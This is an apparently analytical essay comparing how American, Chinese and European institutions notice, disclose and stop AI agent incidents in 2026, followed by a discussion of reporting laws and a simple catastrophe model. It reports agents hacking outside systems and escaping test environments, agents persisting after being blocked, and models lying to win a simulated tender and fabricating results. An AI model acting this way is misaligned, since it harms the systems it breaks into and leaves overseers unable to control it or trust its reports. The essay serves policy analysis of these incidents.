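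The agents were looking for fairly harmless facts, such as which entrance people usually use at a park or zoo. When Amap blocked their ordinary automated requests, they tried other methods. Most attempts failed, and Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main defences. A few requests returned information, including data on visitor arrivals at Chengdu Zoo, but the researchers could not tell whether any agent had read it.

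Tencent replied on 16 October in a post on X, which China blocks. It said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and had not intended them to browse in this way. It also said that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible, that its review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and that it was strengthening its network controls and monitoring. Alibaba declined to comment.

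The two accounts are partly compatible. Swarmchasers uses "rogue" for any agent that acts outside its intended scope or completes a task in an unintended way, so an agent can be rogue without anyone having directed it at Amap. But Tencent based its denial of coordination on its own review of its agents, and Swarmchasers could see only what the agents had done outside the company. No outside group had access to Tencent comparable to the six days that METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI.

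Two weeks earlier, Reuters had published a wider review of Chinese models, carried by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models showed behaviour such as deceiving people, copying themselves or testing the limits on what they could do. In a simulated business tender in March, agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities to win the contract, and kept lying when told to try again. In another study, agents that had failed a task simulated the results and fabricated files.

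Most of these cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures. Some of the agents' developers were not Chinese. The reporters also interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry, and found no evidence that a Chinese-powered agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly breached a test sandbox, but this would not contradict the finding, since a model can leave a sandbox without reaching the open internet.

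The review only partly supports the usual view that China is secretive. Researchers at Beihang University and Peking University helped run the tender experiment and published results that were embarrassing to three of China's best-known AI developers. Chinese companies often release their models' weights, which probably helps because academics can then test a model without the developer's permission. The companies themselves were much less open. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not respond to Reuters, and employees of Chinese AI companies have not publicly warned about their employers as employees of American ones have. A laboratory experiment can show that a model tends to lie, but it can't show what has gone wrong inside the company that made the model.

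### Who noticed, and who told

The table brings together the main incidents. A dash marks missing information.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the victim heard | When the public heard | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister | Australian government inquiry |
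| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI on 19–20 July | Noticed the attack itself; learned whose agents they were on 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, with limited scope |
| OpenAI: DSEwiki | — | Nightingale Collective; OpenAI perhaps earlier | — | 4 September, from the researchers | Nightingale Collective, from public records |
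| Anthropic: four break-ins | — | Anthropic | — | 30 July to 9 September, from Anthropic | Anthropic gathered material for METR |
| Meta: one company | — | — | — | August | — |
| Google: three companies | — | — | — | September | — |
| Tencent: Amap | 28 September to 8 October | Swarmchasers | — | 14 October, from Swarmchasers; 16 October, from Tencent | Swarmchasers, from outside the company |

Leaving aside Meta and Google, where it is less clear who found the problem, the public first heard of these incidents from a victim (Hugging Face), outside researchers (DSEwiki and Amap), a foreign government (Medicare) and a developer (Anthropic's four). No reporter or legislator was the first to disclose any of them. This is a small problem for Rice's argument, which relies on investigative journalism and congressional hearings.

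Reporters and legislators did more once the basic facts were known. Sources told journalists how late OpenAI had noticed the July attack, and an Australian senator's request produced the Medicare emails. The Senate hearing on rogue agents also came after the disclosures. Rice's broader premise, that a democracy has many people who are free to look for mistakes, holds up better than her particular examples. Hugging Face and the Nightingale Collective could both publish what they found without asking anyone's permission.

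The United States narrowly fails at noticing incidents. Hugging Face was quick, but OpenAI had three warnings before the July attack and still learned of it after the victim did. The Medicare breach took almost eight weeks to record. Anthropic found its cases only by searching old transcripts, and at first overlooked one. Noticing incidents may also get harder. Companies rely heavily on reading what their models write as they reason, and Fortune reported that OpenAI's evaluations of a newer model, Astra, had found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

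Outsiders can barely judge how well China's AI companies notice problems, because they don't know what the companies have seen. China's academics have done well at finding dangerous tendencies in models that anyone can download.

The United States narrowly passes the test of telling others about incidents. Anthropic published its own failures. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, but it took about four weeks to tell Australia and did not disclose the wiki episode until researchers had done so. Chinese companies fail the test on the public evidence. Tencent gave a prompt and fairly informative reply, but only after outsiders had published, and no major Chinese company is known to have been the first to disclose such an incident of its own.

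### More accidents, stronger models or more candour

These cases are not a reliable count of accidents, because which incidents become public depends largely on what companies record and publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents taken from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's higher total therefore doesn't show that it is more accident-prone than OpenAI. The collection has no incidents from any other developer, although Google later confirmed that its model had broken into other companies.

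Databases that depend on the news have a similar problem. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies AI incidents from press articles, as in its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). If censors block an article, the incident is unlikely to enter the database. Publication dates can also mislead. OpenAI published six cases at once in September, and by mid-October Fortune had counted 19, most of them from May or June. Someone counting by publication date would think that OpenAI's agents had suddenly started misbehaving in the autumn.

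The excess of American reports could have three explanations, and each predicts something different.

If American companies have more accidents, they should also have more of the accidents that outsiders find without the developer's help. They do, but only by three to one. Hugging Face and the Nightingale Collective each found an American case, the British testers reported a third, and Swarmchasers found a Chinese one. The United States has perhaps seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China, so if accidents rise in proportion to computing power, the gap between two equally careful countries should be even larger. But with only four cases, and no way to know how hard anyone was looking in each country, this is not evidence that Chinese companies are more careless than American ones.

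If stronger American models explain the difference, Chinese agents should show the same tendencies but do less damage, and that is roughly what people have found. The agents on Tencent's cloud persisted after Amap blocked them but mostly failed. Kimi K3's weak results in the British and American hacking test also fit this explanation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese studies showed "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that Chinese developers might have to advance further before they encountered such incidents.

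This explanation can be tested over time. If China is about six months behind, its companies should have models comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol early in 2027, and some may already be training them. Their agents would then be able to do what OpenAI's did in July. If another year passes and no serious Chinese incident has come to light, weaker models will no longer explain why. Either Chinese companies will have learned to contain their agents better, or they will be hiding incidents.

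If the United States is more candid than China about AI incidents, American companies should report incidents that nobody else had noticed, while Chinese incidents should emerge only when outsiders find them. The record fits this prediction well. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that Australian agencies had missed, and Anthropic reported four break-ins that it had found in its own files. But only one case supports the prediction about China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI, told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had anything like the Hugging Face attack, because companies might not report it publicly.

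American companies also differ too much in candour for democracy to be the whole explanation. Anthropic and Google work under the same laws and the same free press, but one contributed 21 incidents to METR's list and the other none. A free press may make openness possible, but managers still decide whether their company will be open.

The known American incidents were more serious than the Chinese ones, and the best explanation is that American models are stronger. American companies also disclosed more of their own incidents, which greater candour best explains. Nobody can yet tell which country has more accidents per AI agent in use.

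Chinese companies may also be telling their government things they do not tell the public. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration said that incidents in which models escaped from test environments at major technology companies showed "extreme loss-of-control risks" and required a high degree of vigilance. Wang did not say whether these companies were American or Chinese. If companies do report privately, the Chinese government could correct some mistakes without the public learning of them. Private reporting would not help a foreign victim, or a foreign developer about to make the same mistake.

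American disclosures, by contrast, seem to have reached China. Reporters were asking Huawei's chairman about such incidents within two months of the Hugging Face attack, and ByteDance set up a unit for the safety of models and agents in the same week as Tencent's statement. ByteDance may have had other reasons, but if American disclosures prompt steps like this, they could help prevent accidents in China.

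## Who must report an accident and who can stop a model

Most of the 2026 incidents became public because a company chose to disclose them or because outsiders found them first. Legal duties and powers matter when a company would rather not report an accident or stop a model. In the United States, the AI laws in force probably did not require anyone to report those incidents, and no agency has a power designed to stop an unsafe model. The European Union has created both a duty to report and a power to stop models, but has had little time to use them. China's government can block a model more easily than the US or the EU can, though it built that power mainly for censorship.

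The table covers the main rules for frontier AI in December 2026. A rule is binding if a government can punish a company for breaking it.

| Rule | Status | What developers report | To whom, and how soon | What the public learns | Who can block or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yearly summary, first due January 2027 | No agency |
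| New York: RAISE Act | Law, but takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | A state office, 72 hours | Yearly summary | No agency |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | No incidents; companies may offer models for review | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before other partners get the model | Very little; the tests are classified | No agency |
| US export controls | Binding | No incidents | — | — | Commerce Department, for access by foreigners |
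| White House Accord | Voluntary | Results of safety checks | A committee of the company's own board | No fixed requirement | The company |
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, with fines since August 2026; code voluntary | Serious incidents | AI Office, "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No general duty to publish | European Commission |
| China: generative AI measures | Binding since August 2023 | Safety assessment; illegal content | Internet regulator, before public launch; promptly for illegal content | List of registered services | Internet regulator and other agencies |
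| China: cybersecurity incident rules | Binding since November 2025 | Larger cybersecurity incidents | Regulators or police, 1 to 4 hours for most companies | No general duty to publish | — |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and guidance on agents | Guidance | — | — | — | The guidance on agents provides for recalls |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. In late January, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two companies publicly known to have done so, OpenAI and xAI (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*).

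These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.
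- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The first three apply only after someone has been harmed, so they exclude most warning shots. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, pointed out after the attack on Hugging Face that the law also expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. A lawyer might dispute this, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Even then, the state would have to show that the agents' deception had made a catastrophe more likely.

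The law would also not cover some large accidents. If an agent cut power to a region because it misread a sensor, the developer could argue that it had never lost control of the agent and that a mistake was not a cyberattack. The developer might then not have to report the accident, even if people died.

The public will learn little about the incidents that companies do report. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), reports need to include only basic facts, such as the date and nature of the incident, and are exempt from public records requests. The state may share them with legislators, the governor and the federal government. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly report, so Californians have had no official count of incidents throughout 2026.

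Two other provisions are more useful for error correction. The largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). This gives officials some information about models that nobody outside the company can use. The law also protects whistleblowers, though according to CalMatters (2025) the protection covers employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who noticed a problem, such as salespeople, would have to rely on other laws.

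California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. That is less than a millionth of the valuation of about $1.4 trillion at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money in September.

SB 53 does not let the state stop a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers keep the ability to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a draft of SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they had this ability. That draft also included yearly outside audits, which the final law does not.

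New York's RAISE Act lost a similar provision. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. New York's law still has a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a similar bill, SB 315, which Amodei lists among the transparency measures Anthropic supported.

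### Washington's voluntary system

A 2023 order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. Trump repealed it within hours of returning to office in January 2025. His administration then treated AI as a race with China that a hands-off policy would help win, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

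By the spring of 2026, AI's growing ability to hack had made the administration more cautious. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but held off because he feared it would hinder American competitiveness. He signed a similar order on 2 June. O'Brien (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

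Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. It covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but likely to mislead its developers would not qualify for review.

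Officials agreed on the details of the framework with the leading companies in August, then declined to publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs some of them from reports and an unnamed source. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. During a review, the company would hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. This last rule could do a lot to prevent accidents during internal use, but participation is voluntary, so a company can avoid the rule by not taking part.

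Officials have a good reason to classify the tests themselves, because a hostile government could learn from them what the United States can detect. Hiding the definition of a covered model is much harder to justify, because courts and reporters who have never seen a rule cannot check whether officials are applying it fairly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants less regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

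The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, is public and more directly concerned with accidents. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) As Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that developers should have four layers of checks:

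1. Internal controls monitor each model during training and use, and prevent it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

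This is a fairly complete plan for correcting errors inside a company. Its weak point is the committee, which can overrule a chief executive only if the rest of the board, the investors and the staff accept the decision. If the committee does nothing, no regulator takes over. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

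The same article mentioned a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The kind of internal team the accord recommends might have given the same warnings to the same executives, and the board committee would have helped only if the warnings had reached it.

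### The order against Anthropic's models

The American government can act quickly to restrict a released model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

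The order was meant to prevent misuse and had nothing to do with the model acting on its own. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government worried that foreigners could use the model for hacking.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter came ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out creating a licensing system. Lutnick relied on existing export law, so he did not need one. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the letter cited a 2018 act on emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the move an escalation in the use of export controls.

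Lutnick partly lifted the halt on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. So within about three weeks of the release, an outsider had noticed a possible fault, told the government, and prompted both a halt and a repair.

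This counts against the claim that only an authoritarian government can stop a popular product before it does harm. The order was about as abrupt as China's suspension of Ant Group's stock-market listing. It is also a good example of a government halting a product on poor information. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which foreigners could use regardless of what the US government decided. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it also reported that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

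Export controls would be poorly suited to preventing accidents. They restrict who may have access to a technology, so they could keep a dangerous model from foreigners while American engineers kept running it inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face began during a company's internal tests. A determined administration might find another emergency power, but the company could challenge it in court, and officials might hesitate to use it for that reason.

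Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a power to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and argued that the June order was none of these. Such a process would probably be slower, but it would give a company less reason to hide a minor fault for fear that officials might shut down its main product.

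### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, these developers have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

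A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

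Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they are obeying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all. Meta still has to report serious incidents, but it can dispute how quickly it must do so.

These categories depend much more on the harm than on its cause, so they suit accidents better than California's do. A regional blackout caused by an AI agent's mistake would probably count. This is arguable, though, because the Act refers to disruption that is "serious and irreversible", and engineers can usually restore power.

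Of the three jurisdictions, the EU has the clearest power to stop a model. The Commission can evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to three percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

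European officials could use this power to remove an American model from the European market, but not to stop the company from using or selling it in the United States. The Act also does not generally apply to models that a company uses only internally, so officials might have had no authority over the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face until it was already causing trouble.

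Italy's privacy regulator has blocked two AI products, though over privacy rather than safety. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. In January 2025, it blocked DeepSeek's chatbot. Both developers were foreign, and as with the 737 MAX, it is easier to halt a product that another country makes. But Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies, so recalling a leading American model could be expensive for Europe too.

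### China's binding rules

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies to pass a safety assessment and register with the authorities before launching a public service, such as a chatbot, that could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services. If a service breaks the rules, officials can order the company to correct or suspend it.

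"Safety" in these rules mainly means acceptable content. The technical standard that companies use for the assessment lists 31 risks. The list starts with content that endangers the state or violates "core socialist values", and also covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. It does not include the risk that a model might escape its developer's control. The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones.

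Two of the 31 concern accuracy and usefulness in sensitive services such as medical advice. The Chinese standard therefore comes closer than SB 53 to covering a chatbot that gives millions of patients slightly worse advice, since SB 53 has no category for that harm. But officials may not test for it thoroughly, because bad medical answers are harder to spot than failures on the political questions, which can get a company into trouble at once, and they don't embarrass the leadership.

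The censorship system would still be useful to a government that wanted to prevent accidents. Officials already examine models before the public can use them, and companies are used to obeying. During the university entrance exams in June 2025, for example, several leading Chinese chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs so that students could not cheat. If the Cyberspace Administration added a test for loss of control to the assessment, it could refuse to register models that failed. But the measures do not apply to systems that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public in China, so they would have missed Tencent's internal agents.

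China's general cybersecurity rules require much faster incident reporting than American or European AI laws do. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report an incident above a certain size, and most other companies have had four. The duty falls on whoever runs the affected network. If a Chinese AI agent broke into another company's computers, the victim would have to report the break-in, but the agent's developer might not have to report anything unless its own network was also affected. The victim may not know whose agent was responsible, as Hugging Face at first did not, so its report might not identify the cause of the attack.

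### China's guidance and its safety association

Chinese officials have written more directly about accidents in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about the possibility that AI could exceed human control. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that the government also published the framework in English, and thinks it was clearly aiming at Western readers. That is a reason not to read too much into the framework's warnings, but an earlier version had already warned that AI might copy itself beyond human control.

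China's guidance on AI agents could matter more in practice because it provides for recalls, which can remove the cause of an accident. Recalling an agent is straightforward if it runs on the developer's own computers, but not if a customer has built it from downloaded weights.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's nearest equivalent to the British and American testing institutes. Chinese universities and state-backed institutes set it up in early 2025. It brings together some of the country's leading safety researchers and represents China in talks with foreign experts, but it cannot inspect a company, demand an incident report or stop a release. CAISI, the American institute, cannot block a release either, but it tests leading models, including Chinese ones.

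In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments, which an industry alliance had organised. These are similar to the White House Accord, but a Chinese regulator could make them compulsory almost immediately, while American regulators would need Congress to act.

Chinese regulators may not want to stop a model. Thorbecke reports that the government has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. But Xi Jinping has told Trump that AI must stay under human control, and Chinese developers discuss the problem. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

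### Models held back because of accidents

No government in these jurisdictions is publicly known to have held back a frontier model because it might cause an accident. The June order in the United States was about misuse, the Italian orders were about privacy, and Chinese regulators have mostly objected to content. China is not known to have stopped a dangerous model in advance, although the power to do so is the strongest argument for authoritarian control.

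It has come closest with OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a person's computer. OpenClaw became very popular in China in early 2026. That March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install it on office computers for security reasons. Such an agent could leak or delete files without anyone intending it, so the notices were probably partly about accidents. However, they applied to state offices, and OpenClaw is a tool for running models, not a frontier model.

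The companies have held back some of their own models. KQED reported in July that OpenAI had paused a model before release because it had escaped from an isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anthropic decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, partly because of concerns about alignment. It had earlier kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, but mainly because hackers might misuse it.

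Neither company was obeying an order, so these cases are the best available evidence that a developer in a democracy will sometimes stop itself. But they are evidence about companies more than governments, because a Chinese company could do the same, and outsiders would not find out if it did so quietly.

### Comparing the laboratories

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by Max Tegmark, publishes the AI Safety Index, the best-known rating of AI developers. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and survey responses from some of the companies.

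| Company | Country | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | D− |
| Alibaba | China | D− |

The three companies with the highest grades are all Western, which supports the view that democratic control is safer. But xAI and Meta work under the same laws as Anthropic, and xAI only tied with Z.ai, the best-graded Chinese company, while Meta tied with DeepSeek and Alibaba. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

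The index gives credit for publishing policies and test results, so it partly measures openness, and a careful company that published little would get a poor grade. The institute acknowledged in its July 2025 edition that self-regulation and information-sharing are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies rely on them less because the state already regulates AI. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, so it may judge all eight companies more harshly than most regulators would. The grades are a year old, so they don't cover the 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI's agents did some of the worst damage.

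In September 2025, CAISI, a US government body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with eight percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

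Both results are mainly about misuse. The second is somewhat relevant to accidents, because an agent that follows whatever instructions it comes across could also make mistakes when nobody is trying to trick it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, and Lutnick used the report to announce that "American AI dominates". The figures may well be right, but an evaluator without a stake in either country's industry would be more convincing. So would a test of how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work.

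### Resignations, polls and an election

In a democracy, pressure from employees and voters is supposed to make up for weak laws. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a good deal of it in the autumn of 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

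These departures are fairly strong evidence for Rice's view that people in a democracy can speak out. Both men criticised powerful companies by name, and no employee of a Chinese AI company is known to have done anything similar. But a critic who resigns is no longer inside the company to notice the next problem. On 8 October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier laboratories. If many left, those who remained would be less likely to object, and outsiders would lose some of their best sources.

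The public was worried too. AP-NORC titled its October poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The following month, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI was a newly prominent issue, but candidates talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer concluded that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, though campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly. The election therefore gave legislators a reason to act on AI, but no specific mandate on accidents.

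By early December, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to report AI accidents or letting an agency block an unsafe model. The executive order and the accord are voluntary, and a later president could drop them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would give oversight to a civilian agency. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that such decisions should be made where people can see and question them, not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

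In November, Amodei outlined a more demanding law, with risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to control the pace of all frontier AI development. He heads one company, his proposal is still an outline, and his competitors have not agreed to it.

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and he has so far preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Even if he signed one in April, it would come nine months after the attack on Hugging Face.

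## When an accident cannot be corrected afterwards

A nine-month wait for a law does little damage if, as Rice assumes, every accident in the meantime is small. But if an accident kills everyone or leaves AI systems permanently out of human control, a free press is no help, and only precautions can protect against it.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known defence of learning from accidents in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Under this strategy, which he called resilience, many people try things, some come to harm, and society learns from the harm and recovers. He generally preferred it to anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, usually through a central authority that decides slowly what people may try. But he accepted that governments should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

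Anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse, as Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety*. Resilience needs much less foresight, but it does need wealth, knowledge, good communication and capable organisations, so that people can deal with problems they did not see coming. A town whose river floods every spring should build a wall, but one that cannot tell whether to expect a flood, a fire or an epidemic may do better with savings and a good hospital.

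In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Short writes that Wildavsky favoured anticipation only when people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. If they had only one of these advantages, he wanted to rely mostly on resilience. Short objects that people became healthier partly because governments did anticipate, for example by monitoring public health. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky denied that the accident refuted his view that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

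Wildavsky also thought that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks. When one bakery fails, other bakers learn from it and the town still has bread. This works only if the failure stays in one place, which may not be true of AI. Copies of a model share its flaws, so a million copies can all fail in the same way.

In his review of *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, and resilience for unfamiliar ones. Frontier AI is unfamiliar and could be catastrophic. Neither of Wildavsky's strategies fits it well, because nobody understands it well enough to predict its failures in detail and humanity could not recover from extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor choose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and argue that drastic measures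 against superintelligence would make things much worse. Their advice is sound if AI behaves like earlier technologies, as they expect, but whether it will is disputed.

### When fixing mistakes is enough

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the first accidents are survivable. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose incidents happen one after another. Each is catastrophic with chance *q*. If it is not, people fix the underlying problem with chance *f*, and if they fail to, another incident follows with the same odds. At each incident the series can end in a catastrophe, with chance *q*, or in a fix, with chance (1 − *q*)*f*. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is therefore

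*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

A fix requires all four steps of error correction. If each step works half the time, independently of the others, *f* is about 0.06. For *f* to reach 0.5, each step would have to work about 84 percent of the time. *f* also cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step, so a country that notices and publicises every mistake but acts on only one in 20 has an *f* of at most 0.05.

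| Chance that an incident is catastrophic (*q*) | Catastrophe before a fix, if *f* = 0.05 | If *f* = 0.5 | If *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

When only one incident in 100 is catastrophic, raising *f* from 0.05 to 0.5 prevents nearly nine out of ten catastrophes. When half of incidents are catastrophic, the same improvement prevents only three in ten. That is still worthwhile, and a larger fall in percentage points, but it leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster. When nine in ten are catastrophic (*q* = 0.9), the risk barely falls. Even a society that fixed every problem after a single incident could not get the risk below *q*, because the first incident could itself be catastrophic. So openness is a good main defence only if small accidents usually come before large ones.

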